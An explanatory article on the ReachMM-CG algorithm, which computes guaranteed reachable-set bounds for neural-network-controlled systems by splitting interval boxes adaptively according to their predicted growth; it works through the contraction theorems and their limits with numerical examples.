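# Contraction-guided adaptive partitioning for neural network reachability, by Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan

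## Why does bounding a neural-network-controlled system require splitting its states?

The ReachMM-CG algorithm computes guaranteed bounds on the states a system can reach when a neural network controls it. It encloses the possible states in boxes and splits a box into smaller ones only when the box is predicted to grow too wide. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, all at the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduced it in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, which they posted on arXiv in April 2023 and presented at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control that December.

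### The closed loop, and what counts as a proof

A neural-network-controlled system consists of a plant, meaning the thing to steer, and a network that steers it. The plant obeys a differential equation

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, w),$$

in which $x$ lists the state variables, $u$ is the control input and $w$ is a disturbance that engineers can bound but not predict. The network $N$ computes the input from the state. A computer cannot do this continuously, so in the model the network runs at a sequence of control instants $t_0, t_1, t_2, \dots$ and its output stays fixed in between: from $t_j$ to $t_{j+1}$ the plant receives $u = N(x(t_j))$. One of the paper's examples is a vehicle with four state variables (two position coordinates, a heading and a speed). Every 0.25 seconds its network outputs a driving force and a front-wheel angle, which should bring the vehicle to the origin without hitting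 a circular obstacle.

The reachable set at time $t$ contains every state the system can be in at that time, given any allowed starting state and disturbance. Simulation only samples this set, so even a thousand safe runs don't prove that a run from another starting point would be safe. Computing the set exactly is intractable in general, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and is usually larger.

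If the over-approximation misses the obstacle throughout the time window, so does the reachable set inside it. This proves safety, because no allowed start or disturbance can lead to a collision. If the over-approximation touches the obstacle, the overlap may contain real trajectories or only the excess that the method added, and the computation can't distinguish the two cases. A loose bound is therefore still correct, but it can fail to certify a safe controller. Similarly, proving that the system reaches a goal requires the whole over-approximation, including the excess, to lie inside the goal region.

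### How boxes become too loose

A box needs only a lower and an upper bound for each state variable, so eight numbers describe a box for the vehicle's four state variables, and computing with boxes takes little computation. But the sides of a box are always parallel to the axes, while actual reachable sets turn, shear and bend.

When an upright square of area 1 is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides of length $\sqrt{2}$ and an area of 2, so half of the box is excess. If the square is first cut into four equal cells and each turned cell gets its own box, each box has an area of 0.5. Neighbouring boxes overlap, so their union has an area of 1.5, and the excess falls from 1 to 0.5. With sixteen cells the union has an area of 1.25, and in general a grid of $k$ by $k$ cells leaves an excess of $1/k$. Halving the excess therefore requires four times as many cells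 in two dimensions, and more in higher dimensions.

The excess from one turn would be tolerable, but a reachability computation proceeds in steps, and each step starts from the box that the last one produced, including its excess. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) works through the classical example, which goes back to Ramon Moore. A square 0.1 wide rotates rigidly about the origin. After every 45 degrees, the computation encloses the rotated box in a new one, which multiplies the width by $\sqrt{2}$. After eight of these steps, the square is back where it started and still 0.1 wide, but the box is 1.6 wide.

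Smaller steps make this worse. A turn by an angle $\theta$ (up to 90 degrees) multiplies the width by $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$, and as the steps shrink, the product of these factors over a full revolution approaches $e^{2\pi}$, or about 535. This is called the wrapping effect. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which the computed set can grow exponentially with the number of iterations while the exact set stays bounded and small.

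Splitting once, at the start, helps only partly. Each of the four cells in the unit square is half as wide as the square, but its box still grows to sixteen times its original width over eight turns. The four final boxes together cover a square 8.5 wide, compared with 16 without the split and a true width of 1. The split halves the starting width but doesn't change the growth rate, so keeping the bounds tight to the end requires splitting again during the run.

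Rotation alone does not make splitting necessary. Zhang and Yap ran the same example with Lohner's method, which tracks the set's orientation internally and uses boxes only for output. Their algorithm covers the set with as many small boxes as a fixed tolerance requires. With Lohner's method it needed 85 at every point of the revolution, but with plain boxes carried from step to step, the number kept rising. Other tools use richer shapes than boxes for the same reason. Harapanahalli and colleagues acknowledge that several of these tools are very accurate, but judge that they require too much computation to check a controller while it runs, which is their intended use.

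There are also sets that no single convex shape can follow closely, whatever its orientation. Zhang and Yap take this example from Eijgenraam: $x$ stays constant, $y$ grows at the rate $x^2$, and the initial set is the segment from $x=-1$ to $x=1$ with $y=0$. After one unit of time, the true set is an arc of the parabola $y = x^2$. Any convex set that contains both ends of the arc also contains the point $(0, 1)$ halfway between them, which differs from every true state by at least 0.618 in some coordinate. Only a union of pieces can get closer, and it may need many of them. Zhang and Yap's method used 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for 0.02.

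### How ReachMM carries a box forward

ReachMM-CG extends ReachMM, an earlier method by the same three people. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan presented ReachMM in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2023. ReachMM combines a bound on the network with a bound on the plant.

The bound on the network comes from CROWN, a verification algorithm published in 2018. Given a box of inputs, CROWN returns two linear functions that enclose the network's output everywhere in that box:

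$$\underline{C}x + \underline{d} \;\le\; N(x) \;\le\; \overline{C}x + \overline{d}.$$

The network verifier computes its bounds by enclosing each neuron's activation function between two straight lines over the range of inputs the neuron can receive, then combining the lines layer by layer. Consider a ReLU neuron, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line runs from $(-1, 0)$ to $(3, 3)$, and at an input of 0 it is 0.75 above the true output. If the range shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.3, the gap at 0 shrinks to 0.075. If the range does not include 0, the neuron is exactly linear there and the gap vanishes. Smaller boxes therefore give tighter network bounds, which is a reason for splitting that is separate from rotation.

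To get numerical bounds from the two linear functions on a box $[\underline{x}, \overline{x}]$, one uses the worse end of each variable's range. For the lower bound on the output, positive coefficients get $\underline{x}$ and negative coefficients get $\overline{x}$. The linear functions stay valid on any smaller box inside the one on which CROWN ran, so they can be reused there without running CROWN again, though they may be looser than those from a fresh run. A fresh run takes a lot of computation, which grows as $k^2M^3$ for a network of $k$ layers with $M$ neurons each, so doubling the width of the layers multiplies it by eight.

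For the plant, ReachMM uses a decomposition function. This is a function $d(x, \hat{x})$ with two copies of the state as arguments (and likewise of the input and disturbance). It equals $f$ when the two copies coincide. Raising the first copy never lowers it and raising the second never raises it, except that the rule for the $i$-th component leaves the $i$-th variable of the first copy fixed. Feeding in the lower corner of a box as the first copy and the upper corner as the second therefore gives a lower bound on the rate of change, and swapping them gives an upper bound. Writing down both bounds for every variable gives the embedding system, a system of differential equations with twice as many variables as the plant:

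$$\dot{\underline{x}} = d(\underline{x}, \overline{x}), \qquad \dot{\overline{x}} = d(\overline{x}, \underline{x}).$$

Solving it takes one ordinary simulation, started from the corners of the initial box. At every later time, the solution gives the corners of a box that contains the whole reachable set.

No trajectory can escape. To leave through the lower face for variable $i$, for example, a state would have to move down faster than the face itself. But the equation for $\underline{x}_i$ moves the face down at least as fast as any state on it can move, given the bounds on the input and the disturbance. The formal proof in the ReachMM paper compares the embedding system with the tightest possible one, whose trajectories preserve the order between lower and upper bounds.

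The rotating square shows both the method and its weakness. Its equations are $\dot{x}_1 = x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = -x_1$. The embedding system is

$$\dot{\underline{x}}_1 = \underline{x}_2, \quad \dot{\overline{x}}_1 = \overline{x}_2, \quad \dot{\underline{x}}_2 = -\overline{x}_1, \quad \dot{\overline{x}}_2 = -\underline{x}_1.$$

Subtracting the lower bounds from the upper bounds shows that each side of the box grows at a rate equal to the length of the other side. Two equal sides therefore grow as $e^t$, and over a full revolution, which takes $2\pi$ units of time, they again grow by a factor of about 535. Using an embedding system amounts to drawing a new box at every instant.

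Feedback adds a second kind of looseness. A box of states and a separate range of inputs carry no information about which input belongs to which state. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023), a longer follow-up, shows the effect on a small linear plant that is stable by itself, with a linear controller that makes it converge faster. The goal is to find boxes around the origin that the system provably never leaves. If the analysis allows any input from the controller's range at any state, it includes inputs the controller would never apply there, and it cannot certify any such box. If it bounds the input separately on each face of the box, it can certify boxes whose ratio of width to height is between 0.5 and 1.25. Substituting the controller into the full equations raises the upper limit to 2.5.

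ReachMM is a compromise between these approaches. Its "hybrid" version, which ReachMM-CG inherits, calls the network verifier once for the whole box, then uses the resulting linear functions to compute a separate control input range for each face. The "local" version runs CROWN separately on each face. For ReLU networks, its boxes are never larger than the hybrid version's, but it needs many more verifier calls.

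Splitting also reduces this looseness, because the input varies little within a small cell, so ignoring the pairing adds little error. This reduction is needed repeatedly because the errors compound. A wider box gives looser network bounds, which give a wider range of inputs, which widens the box at the next step.

### The uniform scheme and its waste

The ReachMM paper already came with a way to split. At each time step it does the following:

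1. Find the smallest box that contains the whole current over-approximation.
2. Divide this box evenly into coarse cells and run CROWN once on each.
3. Divide each coarse cell evenly into finer subcells. These reuse the linear functions of the coarse cell they lie in.
4. Solve the embedding system for each subcell up to the next time step, and take the union of the resulting boxes as the new over-approximation.

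The number of coarse cells sets the number of network verification calls, and the subcells add precision but require some extra integration. Harapanahalli and colleagues list this separation of verification from integration first among the three key features of ReachMM-CG. It is useful there, but the earlier algorithm, ReachMM, already has it in full, though with only two fixed levels. They also describe ReachMM as a "purely initial set partitioning strategy", which does not match the published procedure, because Jafarpour and colleagues stress that they divide the state space anew at every time step and name this as a difference from earlier partitioning methods.

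Starting afresh also has a drawback. In the example of the turned square, the union of the four small boxes has area 1.5, but the smallest box around that union again has area 2. The first step of the next round therefore restores all the area that the cells had removed at the corners. Splitting still helps within each step, because smaller cells have tighter network bounds and their boxes grow by less.

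The larger problem is the amount of computation, because cutting every variable in half produces $2^n$ cells for $n$ variables. That is 16 cells for the vehicle and 64 for a drone with six variables, and a second round of halving makes it 256 and 4,096. A uniform scheme splits every cell, although cells can differ a great deal in how much they need it. Adding damping to the rotating system gives $\dot{x}_1 = -ax_1 + x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = -x_1 - ax_2$. The true set now shrinks for every positive $a$, but the sides of a square box around it change as $e^{(1-a)t}$. With $a = 2$ the box shrinks to 37% of its width in one unit of time, so splitting it is hardly worthwhile. With $a = 0.5$ it grows to 165%.

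When a neural network controls a nonlinear plant, cells can grow in one part of the initial set and shrink in another, and the same cell can do both at different times. Uniform partitioning splits the shrinking cells as finely as the growing ones, and it does so at the first step, before any box has grown. ReachMM-CG measures how fast each cell is growing and uses that rate to determine whether to split it.

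## How does the algorithm decide when and where to split?

ReachMM-CG decides whether to split each cell separately in each control interval, the time between two control instants. It solves the cell's embedding system over a short part of the interval, extrapolates the box's growth to the end of the interval, and splits the cell if the predicted box is too wide.

### The growth test

A width of 0.2 may be harmless in a vehicle's position and serious in its heading, so the user sets a width threshold $\varepsilon_i$ for each state variable. The algorithm divides the box's width in each variable by the threshold for that variable and takes the largest result:

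$$W = \max_i \frac{\overline{x}_i - \underline{x}_i}{\varepsilon_i}.$$

This weighted width exceeds 1 as soon as the box is wider than the threshold in any one variable. For a cell whose weighted width is $W_0$ at the control instant $t_{j-1}$, Algorithm 1 of Harapanahalli and colleagues takes these steps:

1. Run CROWN on the cell to get linear bounds on the network, or reuse the bounds from a larger cell around it.
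2. Solve the embedding system from the cell's corners over a fraction $\gamma$ of the interval.
3. Divide the weighted width at that point by $W_0$. The result is the growth ratio $C$.
4. Predict the weighted width at the end of the interval as $C^{1/\gamma}\,W_0$.
5. If the prediction exceeds 1, discard the partial solution, return to $t_{j-1}$ and cut the cell in half along every state variable. With $n$ variables this gives $2^n$ subcells, and each of them starts again at step 1.
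6. Otherwise, solve the embedding system from $t_{j-1}$ to the next control instant $t_j$ and keep the result.

A cell that has reached the maximum depth skips the test and goes straight to step 6.

The exponent in step 4 comes from assuming that the width grows exponentially. The algorithm measures growth by a factor of $C$ over a fraction $\gamma$ of the interval. If the width keeps growing at the same rate, it grows by a factor of $C^{1/\gamma}$ over the whole interval. For an interval of length $\Delta t$, the estimated contraction rate is therefore $\ln C / (\gamma\,\Delta t)$.

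In the paper's vehicle experiments, the initial box is 0.2 wide in each position coordinate, so a position threshold of 0.25 gives a weighted width of 0.8. The control interval is 0.25 seconds and $\gamma$ is 0.1, so the trial run covers 0.025 seconds. If the box grows by 3% in that time, the predicted weighted width is $0.8 \times 1.03^{10} \approx 1.08$ and the algorithm splits the cell. If it grows by 2%, the prediction is 0.98 and the cell stays whole. The algorithm starts splitting at about 2.3% growth. After a split, each subcell starts at a weighted width of 0.4 and would have to grow by about 9.6% in the first 0.025 seconds to be split again.

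The algorithm goes back to $t_{j-1}$ to split the cell because the network reads the state only at that instant. Splitting there gives each subcell its own, narrower range of inputs for the whole interval, whereas a later split would divide a box that had already grown under the full range.

Whether the algorithm splits a cell depends on the cell's width as well as its contraction rate. A cell with a weighted width of 0.3 that grows by 10% during the trial run has a predicted width of only 0.78, so it stays whole even though it is growing much faster than the cell in the example. A cell with a weighted width of 1.2 that shrinks by 2% also stays whole, because its predicted width is 0.98. Harapanahalli and colleagues describe the algorithm as cutting the cells with the worst contraction rates, but this is accurate only among cells of the same width.

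### The tree of cells

The algorithm stores its cells in a tree. The root is the box around the initial set, and splitting a cell gives it $2^n$ children. Each node holds a box and a flag that determines whether CROWN runs on that box. In every control interval, the algorithm works down from the root and integrates only the leaves. The union of the leaves' boxes over-approximates the reachable set, and each leaf starts the next interval from the box it reached at the end of the current one.

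After each interval, the algorithm also resets every parent's box to the smallest box that contains its children. This matters when the children reuse the parent's network bounds, because those bounds are valid only inside the box on which CROWN ran. Unlike ReachMM, the algorithm does not cut this enclosing box into new cells. Each leaf continues from its own box, so the result excludes the extra space at the enclosing box's corners. If the children drift apart, the enclosing box can still loosen the network bounds, because CROWN must also bound the network over the empty space between them.

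Algorithm 1 never merges cells. After splitting a cell, it keeps all the subcells until the end of the run, even if they all later shrink well below the threshold. An early split therefore adds work in every later interval, which is a good reason to postpone splits for as long as the threshold allows.

### The four parameters

**The width threshold $\varepsilon$** has the most direct effect. As a threshold approaches 0, the weighted width grows without limit, so every cell fails the test and the algorithm splits down to the maximum depth in the first interval. This is uniform partitioning of the initial set. Setting the threshold to 0 for a single variable has the same effect, because $W$ takes the largest ratio. An infinite threshold makes a variable's ratio 0, so that variable never triggers a split. If all the thresholds are infinite, the initial box is never split.

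The vehicle experiments use infinite thresholds for heading and speed, so these variables don't affect the test for splitting. Each split still halves them, which produces 16 subcells instead of the four that would come from halving only the two position coordinates. The extra halving helps somewhat, because uncertainty about speed and heading makes the position box grow. The vehicle's $x$-coordinate, for example, changes at the rate $v\cos(\phi + \beta)$, where $v$ is the speed, $\phi$ the heading and $\beta$ an angle that depends on the front wheels. Halving the ranges of speed and heading slows the box's growth.

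In one group of runs, the position threshold is 0.2, the same as the width of the initial box. The weighted width therefore starts at 1, so any growth in the first 0.025 seconds triggers a split.

The fraction $\gamma$ sets the length of the trial run. A short run takes little computation but requires a long extrapolation. At $\gamma = 0.1$, an error of 1% in $C$ changes the prediction by about 10%. At $\gamma = 1$, the algorithm measures the final width directly, but it has to integrate the whole interval for the test. The published pseudocode then integrates the cells it keeps again from $t_{j-1}$, which doubles their integration time. In a discrete-time system with one integration step per control interval, there is no earlier point to measure, so $\gamma$ has to be 1.

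**The partition depth $D_p$** limits how many times in succession the algorithm can split, and so limits the number of leaves to $2^{nD_p}$.

**The verification depth $D_N$** is the deepest level at which the algorithm runs CROWN. Cells below that level reuse the bounds from their ancestor at depth $D_N$. Above that level, the algorithm runs CROWN on a cell until the cell is split, and then runs it on the children instead.

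### Separation

Harapanahalli and colleagues name three key features of the algorithm: separation, spatial awareness and temporal awareness. Separation means that $D_N$ controls the number of network verification calls while $D_p$ controls the number of cells.

With two state variables, a full tree needs four CROWN calls per control interval at $D_N = 1$ and sixteen at $D_N = 2$. At $D_N = 2$, raising $D_p$ from 2 to 4 increases the maximum number of leaves from 16 to 256, but the number of calls remains sixteen. An interval in which cells split needs more calls, because the algorithm has to run CROWN on a cell before it can test the cell's growth. If the root and all four of its children split in the first interval, the total is $1 + 4 + 16 = 21$. If cells at depth $D_N$ also split, the pseudocode repeats the call on each of them and gets the same result. An implementation could avoid these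 repeated calls by storing the bounds.

A one-dimensional example shows how splitting a cell can narrow the output range without a new call to CROWN. Suppose CROWN finds that the network's output lies between $2x$ and $2x + 0.3$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1. Over the whole cell, the output ranges from 0 to 2.3. Over the subcell from 0 to 0.5, the same functions give a range from 0 to 1.3. Further cuts keep narrowing the range, but its width never falls below 0.3, the gap between the functions. Only a new call on a smaller box can reduce that gap. The paper's error bound has one term for the initial width of a cell, which $D_p$ affects, and another for the looseness of the network bounds, which $D_N$ affects.

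### Spatial and temporal awareness

Spatial awareness means that the algorithm tests each cell separately, so the tree can be deep in one part of the state space and shallow in another. Temporal awareness means that it repeats the test in each control interval, so a cell can stay whole while it is narrow and split later. The paper illustrates both with the tree from a run on the double integrator, a simple system whose input is the acceleration of a point mass. The run used a threshold of 0.1, a partition depth of 10 and a verification depth of 2. A full tree of depth 10 would have more than a million leaves, but in this run some branches end early while others continue through many levels, and the tree deepens over time.

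According to Harapanahalli and colleagues, this puts the cuts exactly where and when they are necessary. That claim is too strong if the purpose is to prove safety, because the test does not depend on obstacles or goals. The algorithm treats a wide cell far from any obstacle the same as one about to touch one, although only splitting the second could affect the proof.

Branch-and-bound methods, by contrast, choose splits to help prove a specific property. They divide the problem into subproblems and try to certify each one. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this approach to neural-network-controlled systems with an algorithm called CLIPPER. CLIPPER can also split the set of states at a later time step, and it splits along one coordinate at a time, whereas ReachMM-CG always halves every variable.

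### Errors in the prediction

Width does not always grow exponentially, and the prediction can be wrong in either direction. Suppose that the width grows linearly and has increased by a proportion $r$ at the end of the interval. After the fraction $\gamma$ it has increased by $r\gamma$, so the predicted growth factor is

$$(1 + r\gamma)^{1/\gamma} \;\ge\; 1 + r.$$

This is Bernoulli's inequality, so for linear growth the predicted factor is never below the true one, and the test errs towards splitting. The algorithm extrapolates the early growth as if it compounded. With $r = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, the predicted factor is 1.344 and the true one is 1.3. A cell that starts at 0.76 would end at 0.99, within the threshold, but the algorithm predicts 1.02 and splits it.

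If the growth accelerates, the test can fail to split a cell that will become too wide. For example, if a point mass has a known initial speed but an uncertain acceleration, the width of its position range increases in proportion to the square of the elapsed time. Suppose the threshold for speed is infinite and the weighted width doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 over the interval. After the first tenth of the interval, the width has increased by only 1%. The predicted width at the end is therefore 0.88, and the algorithm does not split the cell.

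Taking the maximum in $W$ can also hide growth. For example, one variable might stay at 0.8 times its threshold while another grows exponentially from 0.5 to 1.36 times its own threshold over the interval. After a tenth of the interval, the second variable has reached only 0.55. The maximum is still 0.8, so the measured growth ratio is 1 and the algorithm keeps the cell.

In both cases, the cell starts the next interval above its threshold. The algorithm splits it then, one interval late, unless the cell is about to shrink or has reached the maximum depth. The excess the box has already accumulated stays in the subcells.

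None of these errors can make the result unsound, because the growth ratio affects only whether the algorithm splits a cell. If the algorithm keeps a cell, the embedding system gives a box that contains every state reachable from it, as Jafarpour and colleagues proved for ReachMM. If the algorithm splits the cell, the subcells together cover it, so every starting state lies in at least one subcell, and that subcell's box contains the trajectory from that state. Either way, the union of the boxes contains the reachable set at the end of the interval, and the same argument applies to the next interval. The errors can still add computation time through unnecessary splits or loosen the bounds through missed ones.

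The argument assumes an exact solution of the embedding system. The vehicle experiments only approximate that solution, using Euler's method with steps of 0.01 seconds, so the guarantee does not strictly extend to the computed boxes.

### Other tools in the same algorithm

The soundness argument requires only that each cell's box contain its reachable set, so other tools can replace CROWN and the embedding system. The tool for the plant has to accept boxes of states, inputs and disturbances and return a box that contains the reachable set at every later time. Harapanahalli and colleagues list Flow\*, CORA and Hamilton-Jacobi methods as candidates. The tool for the network has to return bounds that remain valid on any smaller box inside the one it analysed. Besides CROWN and its later variants, the paper names LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming and does not scale to large networks,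 and interval bound propagation, which is fast but gives very loose bounds. Only the line of pseudocode that bounds the network and the two that integrate the plant have to change.

However, some of the algorithm's advantages depend on the original tools. A general-purpose tool for the plant receives one range of inputs for the whole cell, while ReachMM's embedding system uses a separate range for each face. Interval bound propagation gives constant bounds instead of linear functions of the state, so in the one-dimensional example above, both halves would inherit their parent's full output range, and the network bounds would improve only with a new call. The paper's theorems on accuracy also apply only to the version with the embedding system.

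Samuel Coogan presented the approach in this more general form at the *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, part of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the abstract of his talk, *Contraction-guided safety and reachability analysis of neural network controlled systems*, he describes getting the network bounds through "carefully selected and infrequent queries to an oracle", a procedure whose answers one can use without knowing how it produces them. He assumes only that the oracle returns intervals or affine bounds (linear functions plus a constant), like those from CROWN.

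The network queries in the vehicle runs can fairly be called "infrequent." Each control interval contains 25 integration steps, but the algorithm needs network bounds only at the start of the interval, and $D_N$ limits how many cells get their own. The algorithm repeats the queries in every interval because the boxes have moved and the old bounds may no longer cover them.

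## What do the contraction theorems guarantee?

Harapanahalli and colleagues support the growth test with two theorems from contraction theory, which studies how fast a system's trajectories approach each other. Theorem 1 limits how far the bounds of a box can be from a true trajectory inside it. Theorem 2 gives a simpler estimate of the growth rate in Theorem 1.

### The rate that matters for boxes

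A system has contraction rate $c$ if the distance between any two trajectories after time $t$ is at most $e^{ct}$ times their initial distance. If $c$ is negative, the trajectories converge. For boxes, it is natural to define distance as the largest difference in any one state variable, which is the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For a linear system $\dot{x} = Ax$, the rate in this norm is the $\ell_\infty$ matrix measure:

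$$\mu_\infty(A) = \max_i \Big( A_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i} |A_{ij}| \Big).$$

To see why, suppose that two trajectories differ most in variable $i$. The diagonal entry $A_{ii}$ multiplies this difference, so it keeps its sign, and a negative entry helps shrink the difference. The other variables differ by no more than variable $i$ does, but in the worst case their differences all increase the difference in variable $i$, so their entries count with absolute values.

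The damped rotation discussed earlier has the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -a & 1 \\ -1 & -a \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows give $1 - a$, the rate at which the square box grew. But rotation doesn't change ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distances, so in the Euclidean norm trajectories of this system converge at rate $-a$ for every positive $a$. With $a = 0.5$, the system contracts in that norm even though its square boxes grow.

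In a nonlinear system, the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of the rates of change) replaces $A$ and varies from state to state. *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, a 2025 tutorial by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, handles this variation by enclosing all the Jacobians over a convex region in a set of matrices and finding the largest matrix measure in the set. That number is a valid rate as long as the trajectories stay in the region.

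### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 applies this idea to the embedding system, whose state is the pair of corners of a box. Let $r(t)$ be the largest gap, in any state variable, between a true trajectory and either bound of the box around it. Then

$$r(t) \;\le\; e^{ct}\,r(0) \;+\; \ell_u\,\frac{e^{ct}-1}{c}\,\delta_N \;+\; \ell_w\,\frac{e^{ct}-1}{c}\,\delta_w .$$

- $c$ is the largest matrix measure of the closed-loop embedding system's Jacobian over the region concerned.
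- $\delta_N$ is the network verification error: the largest gap, at any single state, between the network's output and CROWN's bounds on it.
- $\delta_w$ is the largest gap between the actual disturbance and its bounds.
- $\ell_u$ and $\ell_w$ limit how strongly the plant's embedding system responds to changes in the input and the disturbance.

If $c = 0$, the fraction becomes $t$. If $c$ is negative, the initial-width term decays to zero as $t$ grows, while the network and disturbance terms approach $\ell_u\delta_N/|c|$ and $\ell_w\delta_w/|c|$.

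The proof treats the true trajectory as a box of zero width, with both corners at $x(t)$, and compares its velocity with that of the real box. It turns one velocity into the other in three steps and bounds the effect of each:

1. Moving the corners of the box to the true state accounts for a growth in $r$ of at most $c\,r$ per unit of time.
2. Replacing the disturbance bounds with the actual disturbance accounts for at most $\ell_w\delta_w$.
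3. Replacing CROWN's bounds with the network's true output accounts for at most $\ell_u\delta_N$.

So $r$ grows at a rate of at most $c\,r + \ell_u\delta_N + \ell_w\delta_w$. By the Grönwall inequality, $r$ never exceeds the solution of the equation in which it grows at exactly that rate, and this solution is the right-hand side of the theorem. The disturbance term has the coefficient $\ell_w$ because only the disturbance changes in the step that produces this term.

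### Where cheap splits stop helping

Suppose $c = 0.5$, $t = 2$, $\ell_u = 1$ and $\delta_N = 0.02$, with no disturbance. If the box is 0.2 wide, the trajectory from its centre starts with $r(0) = 0.1$. The initial-width term is $2.718 \times 0.1 = 0.272$ and the network term is $3.437 \times 0.02 = 0.069$, so the bound is 0.341.

Each split halves $r(0)$. Without new CROWN runs, $\delta_N$ stays the same. For two state variables, splitting every cell at the start gives these bounds:

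| Successive splits | Cells | Initial-width term | Network term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.069 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.136 | 0.069 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.034 | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.086 |

The first two splits lower the bound by 0.204 and the next two by only 0.051, although the latter two increase the number of cells from 16 to 256. Without new CROWN runs on smaller cells, splitting cannot bring the bound below 0.069. If the system contracted at $c = -0.5$, the bound would be 0.062 without any splitting.

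These numbers also limit how far the over-approximation extends beyond the reachable set. After two splits at the start, every cell contains the trajectory from its own centre, so every point in the final union is within 0.137 of a state the system can reach.

Suppose the box is instead split twice at $t = 1$, when its bound is 0.191. The gap around each new cell's centre falls to 0.048, then grows to at most 0.105 by $t = 2$. This is less than 0.137 because the late splits also divide the network error that the box has already accumulated. But some of the new cells may contain no reachable states. Theorem 1 still limits how wide those cells become, but not how far they are from the reachable set. The guarantee on excess is therefore weaker for splits made during the run, which distinguish ReachMM-CG from a method that splits only at the start.

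Harapanahalli and colleagues also use the theorem to explain spatial awareness, since each cell has its own region and so its own $c$. But as stated, the theorem takes the worst case over the box on which CROWN ran, so cells that reuse an ancestor's network bounds share the ancestor's $c$ and $\delta_N$. The proof needs these values only inside the cell, so a sharper version of the theorem would give such cells somewhat tighter bounds because they are smaller.

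### Theorem 2

The rate $c$ is hard to compute directly because it depends on all the network's parameters and on how the network interacts with the plant. Theorem 2 replaces it with an upper bound:

$$c \;\le\; c_o + \ell_u L .$$

Here $c_o$ is the rate of the plant's embedding system when its inputs don't depend on the state. The Lipschitz bound $L$ limits how much the bounds on the network's output can change per unit change in the corners of the box. With CROWN's linear functions, $L$ is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any row of $\underline{C}$ or $\overline{C}$.

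The proof uses the chain rule to split the closed-loop Jacobian into a plant part and a feedback part, then bounds the feedback part by the product of two norms. A norm measures the strength of the feedback but ignores its sign, so the bound can be very loose.

With the controller $u = -3x$, the unstable plant $\dot{x} = x + u$ becomes the closed loop $\dot{x} = -2x$. ReachMM's embedding system, which uses a separate input for each face, also has the rate −2, but Theorem 2 gives a rate of $1 + 1 \times 3 = 4$. After one unit of time, the true width is 14% of its initial value, while the theorem's bound is 55 times the initial width.

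Since $\ell_u L$ is never negative, the bound is never below $c_o$, so Theorem 2 can confirm contraction only if the plant's embedding system already contracts without feedback. It cannot show that a controller has stabilised an unstable plant. A Lipschitz constant discards the sign of the controller's response. It is also a coarse substitute for interval bounds, since Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the tightest interval bounds on a function are never wider than its Lipschitz constant implies.

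### From the theorems to the algorithm

Both theorems give upper bounds on the error, and a method with a smaller bound can still have a larger actual error. They therefore don't prove that adaptive splitting is better than uniform splitting. The case for adaptive splitting is that it achieves similar accuracy with less work, which only experiments can test because neither theorem includes the number of cells or the computation time.

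The theorems also assume that the network updates the input continuously, whereas the algorithm holds the input constant between control instants. Harapanahalli and colleagues make this assumption "for the simplicity of analysis", but the difference can determine whether a system contracts. For example, the system $\dot{x} = x + u$ contracts if the controller $u = -3x$ updates continuously. If the controller instead reads the state once and holds its output for a time $h$, the state is multiplied by $3 - 2e^h$. This factor is 0.79 for $h = 0.1$ but −2.44 for $h = 1$, where the state overshoots zero and ends up further away. With repeated updates, the state converges to zero only if $h$ is below 0.69.

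Bullo and colleagues summarise recent results on this problem, which show that if the continuously controlled system contracts, the sampled system is stable for all control intervals below an explicit limit. In this example the limit is about 0.15, which is safe but conservative. However, the result concerns convergence to an equilibrium and doesn't extend Theorem 1's bound on boxes to held inputs.

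Held inputs also affect whether a box contains the reachable set. In the published equations for ReachMM-CG, the input range for each face depends on that face's position at the control instant. In the example, an initial box from −1 to 1 has the upper bound $3 - 2e^s$ after time $s$, and the lower bound is its negative. The bounds cross at $s = 0.41$, when states that started at the top move below those that started at the bottom, and after that they no longer enclose the reachable set. When each face has its own input, the containment guarantee described earlier therefore holds only if the control interval is short enough. Using the whole cell's input range for every face removes this condition but loosens the box.

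The growth ratio $C$ that the algorithm measures also differs from the rate $c$, which is a worst case over a region. $C$ is how much one box grew over a fraction of one interval. Even after conversion to an exponential rate, it includes growth caused by network error and disturbances, which the theorem accounts for separately.

Consider $\dot{x} = -0.5x + u$ with a network whose output is always 0 but for which the verifier returns bounds of ±0.02. The rate $c$ is −0.5. The box's half-width $h$ obeys $\dot{h} = -0.5h + 0.02$, so it approaches 0.04 from any starting value. A cell with $h = 0.01$ grows, and its measured $C$ exceeds 1 even though the system contracts. If the width threshold is below 0.08, the algorithm can keep splitting such cells until it reaches the maximum depth, but each piece grows back towards a width of 0.08 unless the verifier returns tighter bounds on the network.

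The norms differ too, because the algorithm scales widths by the thresholds and Theorem 1 doesn't. If the thresholds are finite, one can rescale the theorem to match. But the vehicle experiments set infinite thresholds for heading and speed, so uncertainty about them counts as zero width, and no finite contraction rate can describe growth from zero width.

### Sharper rates and certified contraction

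Bullo and colleagues name sharper estimates of contraction rates as a first priority for the field. Their tutorial presents one improvement, from *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024). To bound the distance to one known trajectory, one can fix some variables in the Jacobian at their known values instead of letting them range over the whole box.

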